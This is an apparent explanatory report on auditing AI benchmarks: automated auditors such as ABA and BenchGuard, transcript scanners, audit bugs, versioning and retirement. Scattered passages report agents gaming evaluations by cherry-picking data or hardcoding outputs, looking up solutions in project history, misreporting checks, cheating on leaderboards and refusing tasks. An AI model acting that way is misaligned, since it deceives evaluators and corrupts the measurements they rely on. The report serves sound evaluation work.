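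2. The collector works out what counts as a single task. It then writes and runs a script that lists every task in a common format, the manifest. The manifest contains each task's instruction, the locations of its tests and reference solution, and notes on how the grading works.
3. A second agent, the auditor, starts a new session for each task. It opens the listed files and checks them against a fixed rubric.
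4. The auditor returns a list of findings, which is empty if the task is sound. Each finding has a category, a severity, an explanation of the problem and its consequences, the files that support it, and a suggested fix.

The auditor needs the manifest because benchmarks store their tasks differently. A Terminal-Bench task is a folder of files, while a science quiz may have only questions and answers. The manifest puts the tasks in one format, so the auditor can use the same rubric for all of them.

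The rubric has three categories. An instruction issue means the prompt is ambiguous, misleading or incomplete. An environment issue means the container conflicts with what the prompt assumes, for example by lacking a program the agent needs. An evaluation issue means the tests are too strict, too lenient or check something other than the task, or the answer key is wrong.

To rate severity, the auditor imagines giving only the prompt to five competent developers and asks whether most would produce a solution that passes. A task gets 0 if most would pass, even if the work is difficult. It gets 1 (minor) if a developer could find the missing information with deliberate effort, and 2 (major) if even an expert couldn't work it out or if the tests don't match the request.

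In one Terminal-Bench 2 task, the agent has to install Windows 3.11 in QEMU, a program that simulates a computer, and let other software send keystrokes to it. QEMU can receive them in several ways, and the prompt doesn't specify one, but the test tries only a connection at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`. ABA rated this a major instruction issue, and a human reviewer agreed. Naming that path in the prompt would fix it.

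### Reading the task and reading the attempts

In static mode, the auditor reads only the task's definition and grading code. In trajectory mode, it also reads run records and test results from agents that attempted the task. Wang and colleagues tried both modes on eight benchmarks. The share of tasks in which the auditor found a major issue was 8.5 percentage points higher on average with run records.

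The modes often disagreed about which issues were major. On average, static mode rated only 53% of trajectory mode's major issues as major. Some faults appear only when the task runs, such as a website that has changed since the benchmark's release.

An auditor that sees an agent fail might be too quick to flag something that excuses the failure. Wang and colleagues checked for this by comparing tasks that agents passed with tasks they failed. On most benchmarks, the additional flags were not concentrated in the failures. This is reassuring, though an auditor could still be too generous to agents in individual cases.

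### A major issue in a quarter of tasks

The main results come from static mode, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the auditor. Wang and colleagues chose benchmarks cited in at least two of five recent model announcements and added others from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

| Field | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% |
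| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Images and text | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% |
| All | 168 | 34,285 | 25.7% |

Another 15.1% of tasks had only minor issues. In mathematics, where a program can usually check a short answer, most of the major issues were in the instructions. In safety and alignment, about half of the major issues were in the evaluation, which often depends on judge models or detailed marking schemes.

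ABA audited only 200 or 500 tasks from most large benchmarks, so a benchmark with 10,000 tasks often counts no more toward the 25.7% figure than one with 200. The figure is therefore not the share of all benchmark tasks that are faulty.

The safety figure depends heavily on four benchmarks. ABA found major issues in 197 of 200 tasks in BenchmarkCards, 115 of 116 in PrefCleanBench, 26 of 27 in BenchRisk and 176 of 200 in SeCodePLT. Without these four, the share of safety and alignment tasks with major issues falls to about a third. The share is about 27% in the median safety benchmark and 3% in SAGE-Eval.

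When nearly every task in a benchmark has a major issue, the tasks probably share a cause, such as a defective grader or a collector that misunderstood the benchmark and sent the auditor to the wrong files. For example, BenchmarkCards, judging by its name, may document other benchmarks rather than test models. A single such mistake can add 200 tasks to the total, so the 34,285 audited tasks provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tasks would.

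### How accurate the findings are

Wang and colleagues compared ABA's findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed independently. The repairs covered 22 tasks, 18 of which had faults within the scope of ABA's rubric. In trajectory mode, ABA found 14 of the 21 separate faults in those 18 tasks, a recall of 66.7%, or 81% counting three partial matches. One of the 14 is labelled as a fault that the maintainers' repairs did not address. Excluding that fault, the recall would be 65%.

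One of the faults that ABA missed let agents cheat, because the container still held files that helped them solve the task.

Precision is the share of findings that are correct. On the tasks the maintainers had repaired, 58.3% of ABA's findings matched a repair. This probably understates precision because ABA may have found real faults that the maintainers overlooked. On seven other tasks that ABA rated as having major issues, human reviewers fully agreed with 8 of its 11 findings.

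For a broader check, reviewers examined 56 major findings from static mode across 12 benchmarks. They fully agreed with 73%, which corresponds to 41 findings, and at least partly agreed with 91%. The simplest correction to the main result is

25.7% × 0.73 = 18.8%

With only 56 findings, the true precision could plausibly be between about 61% and 85%, which gives a range of 16% to 22%. Counting partial agreement gives 23.4%.

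Even this range understates the uncertainty, because the findings came from an unrepresentative group of benchmarks. None of the 12 covers safety or medicine, which have the highest rates and account for 38% of the tasks with major issues. The 11 that appear in the full list of audited benchmarks contain only about 5% of the tasks with major issues. Precision on the other 95% could be very different.

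The correction also mixes two units. Reviewers judged findings, but the 25.7% is a share of tasks, and ABA reported 14,024 major issues in 8,819 tasks. If a task has two major findings and one is wrong, the task still belongs in the total. The share of flagged tasks that were flagged correctly may therefore be higher than 73%.

The correction also ignores the faults that ABA missed:

true share = flagged share × precision / recall

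Dividing by the recall from Terminal-Bench 2 (0.667) gives 25.7% × 0.73 / 0.667, or 28.1%, which is higher than the original 25.7%. But that recall comes from a different mode, an older model (Claude Opus 4.6) and a single benchmark, so 28.1% is no more reliable than 18.8%.

Static mode seems too lenient on two benchmarks that OpenAI's engineers had also audited. It gave a major rating to only 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI found serious faults in about 82. On SWE-Bench Pro, it gave a major rating to 85 of 731 tasks, while OpenAI's two reviews counted 200 and 249 broken ones. OpenAI may have used a lower threshold, since ABA gave another 142 SWE-Bench Pro tasks a minor rating.

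Wang and colleagues also recalculated scores without the flagged tasks. The top system on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% to 84.1% when they removed tasks with major issues, and to 90.8% when they also removed those with minor ones. Removing hard but fair tasks would also raise scores, so the increase doesn't prove that the flagged tasks were faulty. Some systems moved by eight places in the ranking, but their scores were close. One system that had trailed another by 2 points ended up 0.5 points ahead, a lead well within the variation between runs of the same agent.

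I would treat the 25.7% as the share of tasks worth rechecking. ABA finds them cheaply, at about $0.60 per task.

### BenchGuard, a simpler auditor

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a program that sends a model one request per task containing the instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment settings. The model must check each part in turn, then merge findings that a single repair would resolve. BenchGuard also uses ordinary code to look for simple inconsistencies. ABA's auditor, by contrast, can open files and run commands over many steps.

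Automated audits work well for finding parts of a task that contradict one another. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, the instruction names the file `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution reads a different file. Another task asks for a list of drugs written as SMILES, a text code for chemical structures, but its grading script searches for drug names such as "Foscarnet". Both tasks had passed several rounds of human review.

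Tu and colleagues suggest that experts overlook such faults because they know their own solution too well to notice which steps they never wrote down. In a task from the bioinformatics benchmark BIXBench, the reference program removes two samples that the instruction doesn't mention. All five models in the study flagged this, but the experts who had revised the benchmark hadn't.

The researchers compared the models' findings on 50 BIXBench tasks with 24 faults from the experts' revisions. Wang and colleagues later ran ABA on the same tasks.

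| Auditor | BIXBench faults found | BIXBench findings that matched one | ScienceAgentBench faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA with Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 of 24 | 14 of 28 | 10 of 12 |
| BenchGuard with Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 24 | 12 of 31 | 10 of 12 |
| BenchGuard with five models | 20 of 24 | Not given | 11 of 12 |

ABA leads by only two faults on BIXBench, too few to establish that its longer investigation works better. The ScienceAgentBench numbers are weaker evidence of recall, because Tu and colleagues found those 12 faults in their own audit before the benchmark's makers confirmed them, and nobody knows how many other faults remain.

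Using five models helps more than switching auditors, but it produces more to read. Together, the models reported 383 findings on the 50 BIXBench tasks, many of them duplicates, and 272 of the findings did not match a known fault. Tu and colleagues sorted through those 272 in under an hour and considered 24 strong candidates, which described five separate problems. The five-model audit cost under $15, so the experts' time is probably the larger expense.

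### What run records show

An attempt may fail because the model couldn't do the task, the container crashed, a tool was missing, or the model refused to try. A pass may come from a good solution or from a shortcut, such as copying the answer from a project's stored history. The score reduces each of these outcomes to a 0 or a 1, but the run record can show which one happened.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) usually reports average pass rates, but its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that these hide important details. Bugs and refusals, for example, make a model look less able than it is. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* adds that a pass rate does not show how much better the model would do with a scaffold made for the task.

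A record can also reveal behaviour that no grader measures. AISI looks for models that misreport their progress or leave out important information. For example, an agent might pass a task but falsely claim to have run a check.

Nobody can read all of these records, since one evaluation can produce thousands. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had tested too many models on too many benchmarks to check by hand for cheating, so it built a system that uses language models to review the records.

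### Scanners

AISI worked with the software group Meridian Labs on an open-source tool for reading run records. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool runs scanners over the records to find misconfigured environments, refusals and signs that a model knew it was being tested. A scanner can search for fixed patterns, such as an error message, or ask a language model a question about the record.

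*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), by AISI, CAISI, METR and others, includes a complete scanner for refusals. The scanner has the reviewing model choose between no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal, in which the agent never attempts the task.

Indirect refusals include giving up after claiming that the task can't be solved. That claim is sometimes true, as with the OSWorld task that required the battery level of a machine with no battery data. A scanner that reads only the run record might label an accurate report as a refusal, so someone should check the task before blaming the model.

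The rubric for missing tools in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) rates access failures from 0 to 3. A single error, such as a timeout, is enough for a 2, even if the agent works around it and finishes the task. Only a 3 means that missing tools caused the agent to fail. An evaluator who counts every 2 and 3 will learn how often access failures occurred but will overestimate how often they changed the result.

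NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, recommends designing and validating a scanner iteratively. Inspect Scout can validate a scanner by comparing its results with human labels. The labelled records need to resemble the ones the scanner will read, because false alarms make up a larger share of flags when the event is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records contain cheating, and a scanner flags 90% of those and 2% of the honest ones. It will flag 90 cheating records and 198 honest ones, so only 31% of its flags will be right. On a test set that was half cheating and half honest, 98% of its flags would be right.

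The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many agents on shared software, used a tool called Docent to study how agents' behaviour relates to their success. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covers 2,184 run records from four benchmarks, with GPT-5 as the reviewing model. The researchers compared the success rate of attempts flagged for a habit, such as agents checking their own work, with that of unflagged attempts. This comparison can't establish that a habit causes success, because agents may check their work more often on easy tasks, where they have time left.

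Reading run records can also show that a test needs rebuilding. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to improve published machine-learning models for scientific problems. In a pilot with 12 tasks, agents gamed the evaluation in five, for example by reporting results from only a favourable part of the test data or by writing the final outputs directly into the code.

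The researchers then hid the test data from the agents, had a separate agent calculate the scores, and had another read the records for misconduct. This auditor flagged nothing in the full study. Auditors built on models from three companies caught every known case of cheating in the pilot records. That is encouraging, but known cases may be easier to recognise than subtle ones.

Evaluators who use scanners still have to prove their conclusions. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists among the field's open problems whether the evidence is sufficient and whether claims based on it are valid. A record may show that an agent opened a file without showing whether the file influenced its answer. AISI has released another tool, Transect, which helps evaluators check their interpretation of an agent's work against the original record.

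### Five ways an audit can go wrong

An audit can have bugs of its own. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, documented the ones they encountered while testing five safety benchmarks with two small open-weight models. Their audit edits each question and measures how much the model's score changes. Reformatting or rewording a question should make little difference, while reversing its meaning usually should make a large one. They summarise this as a ratio:

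selectivity = average change after reversing the meaning / largest of (average change after reformatting, average change after rewording, 0.01)

A high ratio suggests that the model responds to what the benchmark is about. But five kinds of failure could each produce a misleading result without an error message.

The first problem is that an edit may never reach the model. Li and colleagues changed the labels on the answer options, but the scoring program built its own prompt and ignored the change. For TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and BBQ, a test of social bias, all of the edited prompts were identical to the originals. A reader would have concluded that the labels had no effect on the models' answers. Li and colleagues recommend comparing the exact text that the scorer uses before and after each edit.

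The second problem comes from extracting answers with a text pattern. The pattern matched only 44% of the replies that Qwen 2.5 7B gave on TruthfulQA, and the program counted the rest as wrong. An edit that changed the model's writing style could therefore change its score without changing any of its answers. A pattern must now match at least 95% of replies.

The third is a scorer that doesn't follow the benchmark's rules. They found three cases:

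- CrowS-Pairs asks a model to choose between a more stereotypical sentence and a less stereotypical one. The program marked the stereotypical sentence as correct, so a score of 99% that looked like excellent fairness meant nearly the opposite.
- In one version of TruthfulQA, the software listed the correct answers first, and an early run of Qwen scored 100%. After they switched to another version and shuffled the options, it scored 48.5%.
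- For ToxiGen, a test of hate speech detection, the scorer compared the probabilities of two words but received only the model's 50 most probable tokens. Usually neither word was among them, so it defaulted to the same answer. Reformatting and rewording then had no effect at all, while reversing the meaning changed the score by 0.2 because the correct label had changed. The ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.01, or 20, an impressive result from a scorer that was barely using the model.

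Li and colleagues introduced the ToxiGen bug while fixing the ignored edits, and noticed it only when they looked at the raw probabilities. They therefore want every fix to come with a test that fails on the old code and an inspection of the scorer's output.

The fourth failure is resampling paired results separately, which usually makes error bars too wide. An original question and its edited version form such a pair, as do two agents' results on the same task. Li and colleagues have weaker evidence for this failure than for the others. They saw a very wide interval for a model they later dropped, but never compared separate and paired resampling on the same data.

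The fifth is a ratio that means different things on different benchmarks. On BBQ, a fair model should give the same answer when the question names a different social group, so a ratio of zero can be a good result. Qwen had a ratio of zero but answered only 34% of the three-option questions correctly, about what guessing would produce, so it may have been either fair or guessing. Better scoring can't settle this, so an auditor has to state in advance whether the answer is supposed to change.

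Li and colleagues combined their precautions into six checks and applied them to ten pairs of model and benchmark. None of the pairs passed, but none could have, because two of the checks weren't fully in place. The result therefore can't be used to judge the benchmarks. Li and colleagues also don't claim that other audits have the same bugs, and ABA works differently. Still, an auditor that reads the wrong grading script has much the same problem as a scorer that ignores an edit, since the report looks normal in both cases.

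### Models that audit their own tests

ABA's choice of auditor could also bias its results, a problem the edited questions don't have. Wang and colleagues drew some of their benchmarks from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, then used Opus 4.7 as the auditor. If a model tends to call a task unfair when it can't solve it, removing those tasks would raise its own score and perhaps the scores of similar models. The comparison of passed and failed tasks doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't separate models by company. A better test would have models from several companies audit the same tasks and then compare whose scores each audit raises.

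An automated auditor may also flag faults because published descriptions of them were in its training data. ABA flagged the pylint and sympy tasks that OpenAI had used as examples of bad tests, and Wang and colleagues stress that it did so without searching the web. But OpenAI published those examples about two months before Opus 4.7 was released, and comments by OpenAI's developers on SWE-bench tasks had been public since 2024. Either could have been in the model's training data. The Terminal-Bench comparison is better evidence because it covers many faults that received less attention.

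Using several models reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove the blind spots they share. All five models in the BenchGuard study missed an ambiguous definition of a "frequency ratio" in BIXBench. Models are also little help in checking answers to problems that none of them can solve, as with FrontierMath in 2024.

The suggested fixes need scrutiny too. Adding a missing detail to a prompt makes the task fairer, but it can also make the task easier or remove the part that tested judgement. People also make this mistake. One expert revision of BIXBench required answers to be decimals, although the grader already accepted percentages.

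Zhong and colleagues usually used Claude Opus 4.6 as the auditor, but it was also one of the agents in the study, and two of the researchers work at Anthropic, Claude's developer. To check for favouritism, the team had three other agents re-audit half of each agent's runs. The verdicts agreed in every case, and people who checked a sample of the clean runs also agreed.

Auditors could use the same idea to find what ABA misses. Experts could review a random sample of the tasks in which ABA found no faults, without knowing its result. About 59% of the tasks are in this group, so if experts found major faults in even 5% of them, the overall rate of major faults would rise by about 3 percentage points. An auditor can also plant faults in good tasks and count how many the model finds. Li and colleagues point out that this works only for faults that somebody has thought of.

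In their audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues automated the collection of evidence but interpreted the discrepancies themselves. They checked eight benchmarks for 15 kinds of failure each, and recorded the presence of a failure separately from its effect on the scores. This separation is useful in automated audits because a long list of real but harmless faults can look alarming.

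Tu and colleagues also leave the final decision to experts, because BenchGuard's confidence ratings are not calibrated. Wang and colleagues release all of ABA's findings with references to the supporting files, so a benchmark's maintainers can check each complaint and reject the bad ones.

Li and colleagues want auditors to publish their own mistakes too. For every bug, the auditor would record how it was found, which results it affected, whether an earlier fix had introduced it, and how much fixing it changed the main result. The record would also include the original wrong number, so that readers can see how plausible it looked.

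## Corrections, versions and retirement

An audit improves a benchmark only if somebody then fixes the faults it finds, and often nobody does. Ryan Marten, who leads Terminal-Bench, describes in its *Continuous Benchmarks* what usually happens. A team spends months building tasks, releases them and hopes no one notices the bugs. The team has little reason to publicise faults, because it wants the leading AI companies to adopt the benchmark, and users don't want to deal with several versions. The faults therefore remain until models master the working tasks and people move on to another benchmark.

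### Why benchmarks wear out

A task can break after release even if nobody changes it. The first version of Terminal-Bench included a task that involved downloading from YouTube, which kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day might not work the next (Terminal-Bench, 2025). For version 2.0, the team built every container in advance so that its contents couldn't change. But agents still had internet access, and Terminal-Bench (2026) lists nine of the 89 tasks as relying on something outside the container that had since changed.

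The team repaired 28 tasks, including those nine, in version 2.1 (May 2026). Eight had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently, and others had instructions that didn't match their tests. User reports prompted many of the repairs. Z.AI, which develops its own models, contributed to 11 repairs.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents on the two versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points on the repaired version, but the agents' ranking barely changed (rank correlation 0.958). Of the tokens agents had used on failed attempts at the changed tasks, 28.8% went to work that proved solvable in the repaired version.

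Solutions also leak, or models learn to find them. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a test of how well agents write software tests, needed a new dataset in July 2026 because models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started looking up the projects' own code. When the local history didn't help, some read the source files of installed packages.

Finally, models reach a benchmark's ceiling. On the *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard at Harbor, which hosts the benchmark, the top five entries score between 85.8% and 87.4%. Their margins of error are 1.4 to 1.9 points, so the benchmark can't distinguish these agents.

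*BetterBench* (2024) was an early attempt to judge benchmarks over their whole life, from design through maintenance to retirement. It divided that life into five stages and assessed 24 benchmarks. *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?*, a policy brief on the work, lists 46 criteria and reports large differences in quality. The framework concentrates on what a benchmark's developers can control. Agent benchmarks have since exposed a limit of that approach, because they can depend on outside services, such as YouTube in the case of Terminal-Bench. Good practice before release doesn't guarantee sound tasks either, as the errors in FrontierMath showed.

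### Terminal-Bench 4.0

In July 2026, Terminal-Bench 3.0 replaced the old tasks with 74 harder ones, and the team announced that it would keep changing them. Version 4.0 followed in August with 66 tasks. The team gave four reasons for removing the other eight, and each reason applied to two tasks.

Two tasks were saturated, which the team defines as every model, large or small, in the latest generation of each family solving the task in all five attempts. Such a task adds the same amount to each of those models' scores. The team removed two others because models refused to do them, so a failure reflected the model's rules more than its skill. This reason is more debatable, since a refusal still leaves the customer's job unfinished. Solutions to another two had become public, and the last two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

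The team also fixed faults in the instructions, environments or graders of 19 tasks (20 according to Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark). Users had reported some of these faults, and the team found others in leaderboard runs.

Following Anthropic's calibration method, the team raised the limits on processors and memory and gave every task eight hours. On version 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues had found that moving the same OpenAI model from the Codex scaffold to Terminus-2 lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points, and that a larger time budget per task closed the gap. With eight hours, leading models rarely or never run out of time, but the benchmark no longer rewards speed. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and still sometimes hit the time limit.

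Anyone can follow the repairs on GitHub, where the team recorded whether each reported fault was real and how it implemented and reviewed the fix.

The tasks needed these repairs even though they had passed unusually strict checks. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), the reviewer Justin Bauer explains that every reference solution had to earn full marks, that doing nothing had to earn none, and that agents told to cheat tried to fool each grader. Bauer then examined whether the hardest tasks could be solved. Most could, but a few that had passed every check could not. In such tasks, the instructions don't match what the grader checks, or the time limit is too short for the work that the reference solution assumes. Bauer also ran reference solutions in parallel and back to back, which exposed failures that don't appear in a single clean run.

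### What the version number means

Terminal-Bench borrows its three-part version numbers from software development. Each part tells users what to do with old results. A change to the first number means run the agents again, a change to the second means grade their saved work again, and a change to the third means reuse the old results. Here is how the rule would treat three invented changes to version 4.0.0:

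| Change | Next version | What happens to an old leaderboard entry |
|---|---|---|
| One task gets more memory | 5.0.0 | The agent attempts that task again, and its results on the other 65 carry over |
| A grader stops rejecting correct files that end in a blank line | 4.1.0 | The new grader checks the files saved from the old attempts, so the score may change without any new calls to the model |
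| Someone corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation | 4.0.1 | The score carries over unchanged |

According to Terminal-Bench's account of version 3.0, the agent and the grader run in separate containers. When an attempt ends, the harness saves the agent's files and copies them to the grader's container, so a later grader can regrade the attempt using the same files.

The rule applies to each task separately, and the benchmark's version number reflects the largest change to any task. Rewording one prompt can therefore produce version 5.0.0, and a reader can't tell from the number whether one task changed or all of them did. In version 4.0, the new resource limits affected every task, so every agent had to run again.

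How much work a fault causes can depend on how the team repairs it. In the old task `query-optimize`, the instructions called for code for PostgreSQL, a database system, but the tests checked for the output of a different system, Spark SQL. Under the current rule, changing the instructions to match the tests would require new runs, while changing the tests would require only regrading. Changing the tests would also be fairer, because agents that had followed the instructions would get credit.

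Regrading works less well when a repair closes a loophole. An old attempt that used the loophole will change from a pass to a failure, but the model might have solved the task honestly without it, and only a new run can show whether it would have. Terminal-Bench already faces this problem, because version 4.1 kept the same 66 tasks but hardened them against cheating, according to a November 2026 notice below Snorkel AI's *Evaluating coding agent capabilities with Terminal-Bench* (2025).

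The third category also has a weakness. It includes fixing the version of a software library that used to update automatically, so old results carry over even if the agents ran with a different version.

### Change logs and quality labels

Epoch AI also uses three-part version numbers, but they describe its own setup rather than the tasks. Its setup for SWE-bench Verified reached version 2.0.3 in March 2026 and used containers built to the specifications of SWE-bench version 2.1.0, so a reader needs both numbers to know what Epoch AI ran. Each entry in its change log has a date and a note on whether scores should change. In February, Epoch AI fixed a bug in how it counted tokens for Google's models and noted that this affected no model it had already tested. These notes are mostly predictions. For small updates, Epoch AI does not report rerunning models to confirm that scores stayed the same.

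When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, it kept the old version available beside the new one. Someone who finds a score from early 2026 can still look up the version it came from.

Quality labels are meant for people who won't read a change log. In an earlier review, Epoch AI estimated the error rate of SWE-bench Verified at 5% to 10% and called it "relatively low". By September 2026 it had labelled the benchmark "Flawed", after OpenAI's audit found serious faults in at least 16.4% of the tasks. The label is easy to notice, but readers can't learn from one word whether the scores are too high or too low, or by how much.

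METR's March 2026 correction fits none of Terminal-Bench's three categories, because METR changed only its formula for time horizons and didn't need to rerun or regrade anything. A version rule that covers only tasks and graders would miss such a change, so the statistical analysis needs a version number too.

An update can also treat old and new models differently. Scale Labs raised the step limit for agents in SWE Atlas from 250 to 500, but only for newer models. If the older models' scores still come from runs with 250 steps, part of any improvement by newer models over older ones comes from the extra steps. Scale Labs at least announced the change at the top of the page.

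### When to retire a benchmark

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified because of faulty tests and contamination, as it explained in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. Slow progress alone would not have justified this, since scores also level off when the remaining tasks are sound but very hard.

This case and Terminal-Bench's suggest four grounds for retiring a benchmark, provided that a new version can't fix the problem:

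1. The best scores differ by less than their margins of error.
2. Faults in the tasks or graders explain most of the remaining failures.
3. Models can remember or look up enough solutions to change the comparisons that people care about.
4. Nobody answers fault reports or repairs broken environments.

SWE-bench Verified probably met the second condition by early 2026, when it had almost as many faulty tasks as the best model had failures.

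Terminal-Bench 2.1 meets the first condition, but only for the strongest agents. The lowest score on its leaderboard is 58.6%, so the developer of a small, cheap model could still learn from it. *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, by members of Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argues that saturation is less alarming than it seems.

Developers and evaluators rarely stop using a benchmark at the same time. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified about six months before Epoch AI labelled it, and Artificial Analysis stopped using SWE-Bench Pro while OpenAI still recommended it. A customer comparing two companies' announcements during those months could easily have found that each reported a different benchmark, with no way to compare the scores. A company can also choose to stop using a benchmark just before a rival overtakes it, so that its last published score still looks good.

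New versions of the same benchmark cause a milder form of this confusion. Three weeks after Terminal-Bench 2.1 came out, Epoch AI was still taking its data from the 2.0 leaderboard. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page is marked "Archived", yet it includes a result for GPT-6 Astra from September, after version 4.0 had appeared. That late entry is useful because it lets readers compare the two versions for at least one model. Astra scored 87.4% on the old version and 58.2% on the new one. Evaluators who switch benchmarks could provide this comparison deliberately by running a few models on both.

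### What revision costs

The most obvious drawback of a new benchmark version is that old scores are no longer comparable with new ones. The table shows several models' scores on successive versions of Terminal-Bench, with the latest figures from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* results page.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
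| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

Fable 5's score fell 50 points between the May and July versions, then rose almost 11 in August, although the model did not change. The drop came from harder tasks. The removal of tasks explains only part of the gain. Fable 5's score on version 3.0 corresponds to about 25 of 74 tasks. Even if it had failed all eight tasks that the team later removed, removing them would raise its score only to 37.9% (25 of 66). At least 6.6 points of the gain must therefore come from the repairs, the larger resource limits, chance, or differences in how the model ran. The announcement of version 3.0 gives no effort settings, so nobody can use the published scores to separate these causes.

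Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were practically tied on version 3.0, but Fable 5 leads by 7.2 points on version 4.0, more than the margins of error explain. Both results may be fair, since the two versions allow different amounts of time and computing power. But someone who saw only the newer result would view the two models differently because of changes the maintainers made.

Maintainers' changes can favour some models and agents over others, whether maintainers want this or not. Longer time limits help slow agents, and removing tasks that some models refuse helps those models. Maintainers usually make such decisions after seeing which ones failed. They also decide who has cheated. After people found cheating on the 2.0 leaderboard, Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* announced that the team would require run records for every pass, give zero to attempts that exploited a loophole,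 and take down dishonest submissions. The team decides case by case whether an organisation whose submission was taken down may submit again.

Companies with models on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard also help maintain the benchmark. OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.AI and SpaceX AI help fund the runs, and a developer has more reason to investigate a task that its own model fails than one that a rival's model fails. Nothing suggests that this incentive has skewed the benchmark, and the public record of each repair would help outsiders notice if it did.

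A full run of version 4.0 costs between about $100 and $9,600, depending on the model. The listed costs of 22 leaderboard entries total roughly $80,000, or about $1,200 per task. Rerunning only the task whose prompt was repaired would save nearly all of that money, which is the best practical argument for giving each task its own version number.

Maintainers can't rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn, whatever their budget. METR had this problem when it enlarged its set of tasks. Maintainers can still give a withdrawn model a new score by regrading its saved work, but the model drops out of the comparison once they add a task.

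### The case for leaving a benchmark alone

People who prefer frozen benchmarks want the tasks, graders and limits to stay the same. Someone can then compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026, even if the older model is no longer available. Other laboratories can repeat the test, and nobody can adjust the rules after seeing the results.

Frozen benchmarks also keep their faults, but a constant fault can do little harm to a comparison. If 10% of the tasks are impossible, every model fails them and the ranking stays the same. The evidence partly supports this. Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired almost a third of the tasks and barely changed the ranking, and the ranking on FrontierMath stayed similar after its corrections. The ranking on GSM8K did change, but models were already close to the ceiling. Freezing a benchmark therefore seems reasonable while the best models are well below the ceiling,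 and less so once they approach it.

Old faults in a benchmark matter more to people who need the score itself than to people who need only the ranking. A safety team testing whether a model can do a dangerous task can't ignore a 12-point error, even if every other model's score has a similar one.

Agent benchmarks are also hard to freeze, because a task that uses the internet changes when the internet does. Someone who runs the old YouTube task today isn't repeating the original test, even if every file is identical. The case for freezing is weakest for benchmarks like Terminal-Bench, which gives agents open access to the web, and strongest for self-contained questions, which can stay the same for decades.

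Marten argues that frequent updates and easy comparison are compatible, because each leaderboard belongs to one exact version. This answers much of the objection, since anyone who wants a fixed reference can keep using version 4.0.0. But that version is useful as a reference only if people keep testing new models on it, and most attention goes to the newest leaderboard.

Maintainers could reduce the conflict by publishing a second score based only on tasks that haven't changed. Versions 3.0 and 4.0 share 66 tasks, and the team repaired 19 of them, which leaves 47. Even those have new resource limits, so maintainers would still need to run some agents under both the old and new limits to compare the versions.

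## Disclosure, access and responsibility

A benchmark's version number and change log are useful only if people who publish scores say which version they ran. Company announcements may give little more than the benchmark's name and a percentage.

### What developers announced in 2025

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers every benchmark named in the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 prominent developers, four of them Chinese. The researchers copied the benchmarks by hand, merged trivial variants of the same test, and sorted the tests by what their makers claimed they measured.

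The researchers found 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer and 89 (38.5%) each appeared in only one release. The most popular, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of releases, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16.0%. The last two percentages fit a total of 94 releases rather than 139, probably because the researchers counted different sizes of the same model as one release.

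For those 146 benchmarks, a reader can't compare two developers' own announcements. Companies often print rivals' scores beside their own, which helps, but the reader then relies on one company's account of everyone's results. In the 63.2% figure, a test that appeared once counts as much as AIME. Nearly three quarters of releases named at least one of five popular tests of general knowledge, so many models share a benchmark. But the shared benchmarks are mostly exam questions in mathematics and science, which are weak evidence of how well an agent does office work.

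Developers also put the same test in different categories. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader who compares two companies' "reasoning" scores may be comparing a programming test with a science test.

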